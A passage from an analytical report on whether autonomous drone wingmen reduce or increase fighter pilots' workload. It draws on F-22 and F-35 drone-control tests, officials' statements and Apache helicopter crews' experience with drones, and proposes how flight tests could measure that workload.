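Lockheed has worked on a similar problem for the Apache helicopter. *Data Fusion for the Apache Longbow* describes software that automatically combines drone data with the crew's own picture, which would take the crew significant work to do by hand. If software combined data from autonomous wingmen the same way, the pilot could gain several sensors with little extra work.

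But the software also has to put the wingman in the right place, a task that sensor fusion doesn't involve. The F-35's radar is attached to the jet, so pointing it takes no effort from the pilot. A wingman 20 kilometres away needs a route, fuel and protection, and the best position for measuring range may be within reach of an enemy missile. In Dudek's study, pilots repositioned their drones in nearly a third of the cases in which they had used a command correctly.

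The relief came from tasks that the software took over completely. The pilot doesn't approve each change in where the radar scans, for example. An autonomous wingman that asked for approval before each manoeuvre would give the pilot a new stream of decisions. It is easier to leave a radar alone because a badly chosen scan usually wastes only a moment, while a wingman's mistake can reveal the formation or destroy the wrong target. People will therefore want to approve some of a wingman's actions, so workload will fall less than it did with sensors.

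Fusion mostly gathers and interprets information, while a wingman also chooses and carries out actions. This difference also matters when the automation fails. The pooled experiments that ranked systems by degree of automation gave some evidence, from very few studies, that people recover worse when automation that chooses their actions fails. A pilot who doubts a fused track can have the sensors look again, but checking can't undo a shot the wingman has already fired.

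The F-35's fusion software was still producing ambiguous displays when the first service declared the jet ready, and many of the faults took years to correct. Early autonomous wingmen may have similar faults, so the first pilots to fly with them could have more work than later ones. Reports from the wingmen's first years would therefore be limited evidence of whether they relieve pilots or add to their workload in the long run.

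A pilot leading autonomous wingmen may also have to handle more faults. In a formation of four F-35s, each pilot resets the systems of one jet. If one pilot leads four wingmen, each averaging one fault every 32.5 hours, the chance of a fault among them on a two-hour flight is the same 22 per cent, but that pilot alone would have to deal with it, in addition to any faults in the crewed jet. Wingmen that reset themselves would reduce the burden, and most faults may not need the pilot's attention. Air forces will know how often faults need it only if the aircraft record each one automatically, which the F-35's maintenance system has not done for pilots' resets.

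Finally, the enemy can shoot a wingman down. When the F-35 loses one sensor's view of a target, fusion can often continue the track with another, and the pilot may not need to do anything. When the formation loses a wingman, it also loses that aircraft's missiles and jammer. Software can update the picture without the missing sensor, but someone has to decide whether the mission can continue and which remaining aircraft should take over the lost wingman's job.

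## What have flights with real drones shown about workload?

Between October 2025 and October 2026, F-22 pilots directed drones in flight in at least three tests. The F-22 has one seat, so the pilots had to fly their own jet while directing the drone. The tests were more realistic in that respect than the Munich simulator missions, in which the participants' jet flew mostly on autopilot. But each pilot directed only one drone, and the public accounts include no measure of workload.

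| Flight | Drones | What the pilot did | Workload measure in public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, October 2025 | One MQ-20 | Used a tablet to direct the drone through a mission | None |
| Edwards Air Force Base, February 2026 | One MQ-20 | Ordered manoeuvres, waypoint changes, patrols and simulated engagements | None |
| October 2026 | One YFQ-44A | Gave broad orders, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks | None |

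The flights show that one person can fly an F-22 and direct a drone at the same time. The difficulty depended partly on how much the pilots knew in advance. According to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities*, the pilot in Nevada took the drone through "a specific mission profile", which suggests a planned sequence. Airforce Technology reported that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or simulated tasks in the October 2026 flight. A pilot following a plan has to give each order at the right time, but a pilot in a fight also has to work out what the drone should do. In Olsen and Wood's experience, giving the command is a minor part of working with several robots, so a scripted flight may leave out most of the work.

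The Air Force plans to use data from the October 2026 flight for software integration, further testing and developing its ideas about how to use the drones, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). None of these purposes requires testers to measure how demanding the flight was for the pilot, though they may have asked.

### Working a tablet while flying a jet

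The Nevada flight took place on 21 October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, worked on it with Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22, and the radio maker L3Harris. An executive at Lockheed Martin (2025) said the flight showed single-seat aircraft commanding drones with "simple and intuitive interfaces in the cockpit".

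SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, citing The War Zone, reports that General Atomics' vice president of advanced programs admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard. His company sells drones that pilots would command this way, so his admission deserves more weight than Lockheed's praise. It also fits Penney's objection to strapping a generic tablet into the cockpit. But "hard" could mean anything from a few extra seconds of looking down to a missed missile warning.

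The F-22 pilot in the February flight at Edwards may still have used a tablet, as the pilot in Nevada did, but with different software. SlashGear wrote that government autonomy software running on the F-22 itself replaced the tablet, and that the new interface gave more seamless control. However, AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) reported that the pilot used a "pilot-vehicle interface" called Bashi, from the software company Autonodyne, and FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* reported that the "pilot-vehicle interface" in Nevada was a tablet. Moving a program to the jet's own computer reduces the pilot's work only if it also changes where the pilot has to look or how many steps an order takes.

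The radio link may also have been easier to use in these tests than it would be in combat. FlightGlobal noted that the F-22 strictly limits its radio and sensor emissions to avoid detection, which has made it hard to communicate even with other crewed aircraft. In Nevada, L3Harris put a new radio in each aircraft. A pilot who has to limit transmissions in combat would get fewer interruptions from a wingman but would also know less about what it was doing.

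### Larger tests and the Emerald Flag exercise

Crewed fighters also flew beside the Air Force's two new drone designs in the summer of 2026, but their pilots did not control the drones (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In another test, an F-35 pilot used a tablet to command an airborne MQ-20 while the F-35 was on the ground (General Atomics, *GA-ASI and US Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming*). Because the pilot was not also flying an aircraft, the test provides little evidence about workload in flight.

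In a demonstration reported in General Atomics' *Latest GA Autonomous Jet Demo Features Live Air-to-Air Engagement Capability*, one person directed four drones, one real and three virtual. The operator sent them to investigate several targets and, once the targets proved to be threats, ordered an attack. The drones then moved into position, simulated missile launches, assessed the damage and returned to patrol without further orders. If this worked as reported, the operator had little to do after ordering the attack. But General Atomics calls this person an operator, not a fighter pilot in flight, and the account mentions no failures.

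Trials of the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a drone that Boeing first developed for the Royal Australian Air Force, have not filled the gap. The drone flew with American and allied aircraft in the Valiant Shield exercise in June and July 2026. Boeing said that the exercise provided information about deploying and sustaining it, according to AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*. At a July exercise in Nevada, the U.S. Air Force assessed how to service, refuel, arm and relaunch the YFQ-44A. Staff from its operational test centre collected data there, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The exercise focused mainly on ground crews' work, but these testers could also measure pilots' workload in later exercises.

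The Air Force's own designs were due to join a large exercise, Emerald Flag in Florida, for the first time in December 2026. On 3 December, an Air Force spokesperson confirmed that they had left their base in Nevada. According to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026), flight trackers showed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s landing in Florida. The Air Force had announced no results at that point.

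Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the unit preparing the drones for service, said in September that Emerald Flag would be the first time the drones joined older and newer crewed fighters in an attack on enemy air power. He expected a small event that would help build trust, and he wanted to know whether the radio and the button for designating a target worked properly. Those are sensible first checks, but a working button can still take too long to find during a missile attack. The exercise will show how the drones affect workload only if someone records what the pilots were doing when they pressed the button.

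### How many drones do officials expect a pilot to handle?

The Air Force has not publicly settled on how many drones it expects one person to manage. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reported proposed ratios of three to eight drones per crewed fighter. The higher figure appears to come from coverage of Lockheed's technology for the F-35. If so, it is the number of drones the equipment could control, which may be more than a pilot could manage.

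In the earlier fan-out example, a pilot who keeps some time spare has 20 per cent of it, or 12 seconds a minute, for wingmen. Dudek's pilots took about nine seconds to give an order. At that speed, a pilot could give each of three drones an order every two and a quarter minutes, or each of eight drones one every six minutes, with no time left to check on any of them. A pilot could manage eight drones only if they accepted orders as groups or needed very few orders.

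Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force under President Biden, is more encouraging. In July 2026 he said that pilots with autonomous wingmen were easily beating pilots without them and losing no crewed fighters. Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) reported that his evidence came from simulations in which people in mock cockpits fight simulated threats together. He also recalled a young fighter pilot who said that the drones "are going to save our lives", which would be an excellent reason to buy them even if they made pilots busier. But Kendall gave no workload figures, and a side with extra armed aircraft should win more often regardless of workload.

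Kendall added that the first batch of drones will all be weapons carriers, and that the Air Force could put sensors and perhaps jammers on the next batch. A drone that only carries missiles can spare a pilot the dangerous approach to a target, but it can't take over scouting or jamming. Pilots might therefore have to command wingmen several years before they get all the help that advocates have in mind.

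At a conference on simulation and training in December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Trevithick reported that Cropsey wanted drones to present pilots with simple decisions, as a phone hides complicated electronics behind a simple screen. Cropsey also said that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators, though he was speaking generally, not about pilots with drones. He offered his judgement without measurements, but his office buys these aircraft, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

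His remarks don't conflict with Kendall's, which were about winning. Neither man said how many drones a pilot had commanded in a measured trial. Such a number would mean little unless the mission were also specified, because drones need more attention in a fight than on patrol.

### What can Apache crews tell us?

US Army crews of the Apache attack helicopter already work with drones, and they are the closest example in service to a fighter pilot with autonomous wingmen. In the Apache's two-person crew, the pilot flies the aircraft and the copilot-gunner operates the sensors and weapons. Depending on the equipment, the crew may only watch a drone's video, or may also point its camera or direct its flight. These jobs take very different amounts of work, so "controlling a drone" is a poor description of the workload by itself.

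The Apache's history is close to the test that fighter pilots need, in which a drone replaces a human partner. Apache crews used to fly with the OH-58D Kiowa Warrior, a crewed scout helicopter that went ahead of them. The Army retired the Kiowa Warrior in 2017 and used RQ-7 Shadow drones for scouting instead, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*.

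Maj. Gen. Cain Baker, who commands the Army's aviation centre, said at a conference in October 2026 that the scout crew in front of him "was not calling me every two seconds", because it knew how to manoeuvre and what he needed. He said the tablets, data feeds and extra radios now going into helicopter cockpits overload pilots. Baker wants drones that share sensor information with one another and avoid threats without consulting the cockpit about every sighting. He said the Army has tested such behaviour, but he didn't give results.

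Baker was arguing for better drones and may remember the best scout crews more readily than the average ones. His remarks are an experienced commander's opinion and can't replace workload scores from Apache crews. Still, he worried less about steering drones than about their interruptions, which also pushed workload past the limit in the American model of three drones against four aircraft.

Even good scores from Apache crews would be only a limited guide to workload in a single-seat jet. If an Apache crew can't manage a drone, a single-seat pilot with the same controls almost certainly can't either, but if the crew manages easily, the single-seat pilot may still be overloaded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flying takes up 50 per cent of the pilot's capacity, sensors and weapons take up 50 per cent of the copilot-gunner's, and a drone adds 20 points to the copilot-gunner's load. The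 copilot-gunner would reach 70 per cent and cope, but one person doing all three jobs would need 120 per cent.

The sum overstates the workload in some jets. A fighter cruising at high altitude needs much less steering than a helicopter close to the ground, and sensor fusion does some of the copilot-gunner's work. If flying took 20 per cent and sensors 30, the same drone would bring a lone pilot's total to 70 per cent. A lone pilot also doesn't have to talk to a second crew member.

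For these reasons, the most useful number from Apache crews would be the change in the copilot-gunner's workload on the same mission with and without a drone. That change estimates the workload one drone adds, $c$ in the earlier formula, for a slower aircraft that mainly scouts. A crew average would be misleading, because if the pilot is at 30 per cent and the copilot-gunner at 90, the average is a comfortable 60 even though the copilot-gunner is close to missing something.

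### What would a flight test have to record?

To find out whether autonomous wingmen relieve pilots, testers would need the same pilots to fly with human wingmen, autonomous wingmen and no wingmen, on missions with the same enemies and goals. Different pilots should fly the missions in different orders so that practice doesn't favour whichever setup comes last. Even a successful demonstration with one drone can't show that it relieved the pilot if there was no comparison flight.

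Tests would also have to vary the number of drones. In NASA's ground study, reported workload doubled when the number of drones rose from one to three, so a result with one drone could badly underestimate the effort of commanding a pair. Testers could fly one real drone and add virtual ones to the pilot's display, as General Atomics did. This makes larger formations affordable, though virtual drones may be more reliable than real ones.

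Testers would need to record the time of every order, drone message, radio call, warning and glance at the controls on the same clock. They could then find the busiest minutes and compare them across missions. As in Dudek's simulator, they could slip the pilot's call sign into ordinary radio traffic and count how many calls the pilot missed, so they would not need to sound buzzers in the cockpit. After landing, they could replay the busiest minutes and ask the pilot to rate each one, instead of giving one score for the whole flight.

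In tests, the drones should sometimes fail without warning. To keep this safe, testers could falsify a drone's reports without touching its flight controls, for example by making it report a decoy as a radar or stop sending its position. They would measure how long the pilot took to notice the failure, how long the correction took and how long the pilot watched that drone more closely afterwards. Without these failures, a pilot who was dangerously neglecting the drones would appear to have a low workload.

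The number of pilots matters too. For a comparison in which each pilot flies both kinds of mission, the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance threshold is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the average difference in workload and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies from pilot to pilot. If it varies by 12 points on NASA-TLX, about 12 pilots would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points. A difference of 5 points would take about 46. The participants should include junior pilots from ordinary squadrons as well as test pilots.

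Having 46 pilots fly several missions each in real F-22s would be very expensive. Kendall and Cropsey both favour doing much of the experimenting in simulators, which is sound advice here. The Air Force could run the full comparison in simulators and repeat a few of the same missions in the air with some of the same pilots. If workload in the busiest minutes were much higher in flight, because of hard turns, noise or radio delays, the simulator estimates would need correcting before anyone used them to decide how many wingmen to give a pilot.

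The Air Force may want to classify the results, as the Pentagon did with the F-35's main operational tests. It could keep the tactics and win rates secret and still publish how workload and missed radio calls differed between pilots with human wingmen and pilots with autonomous ones.
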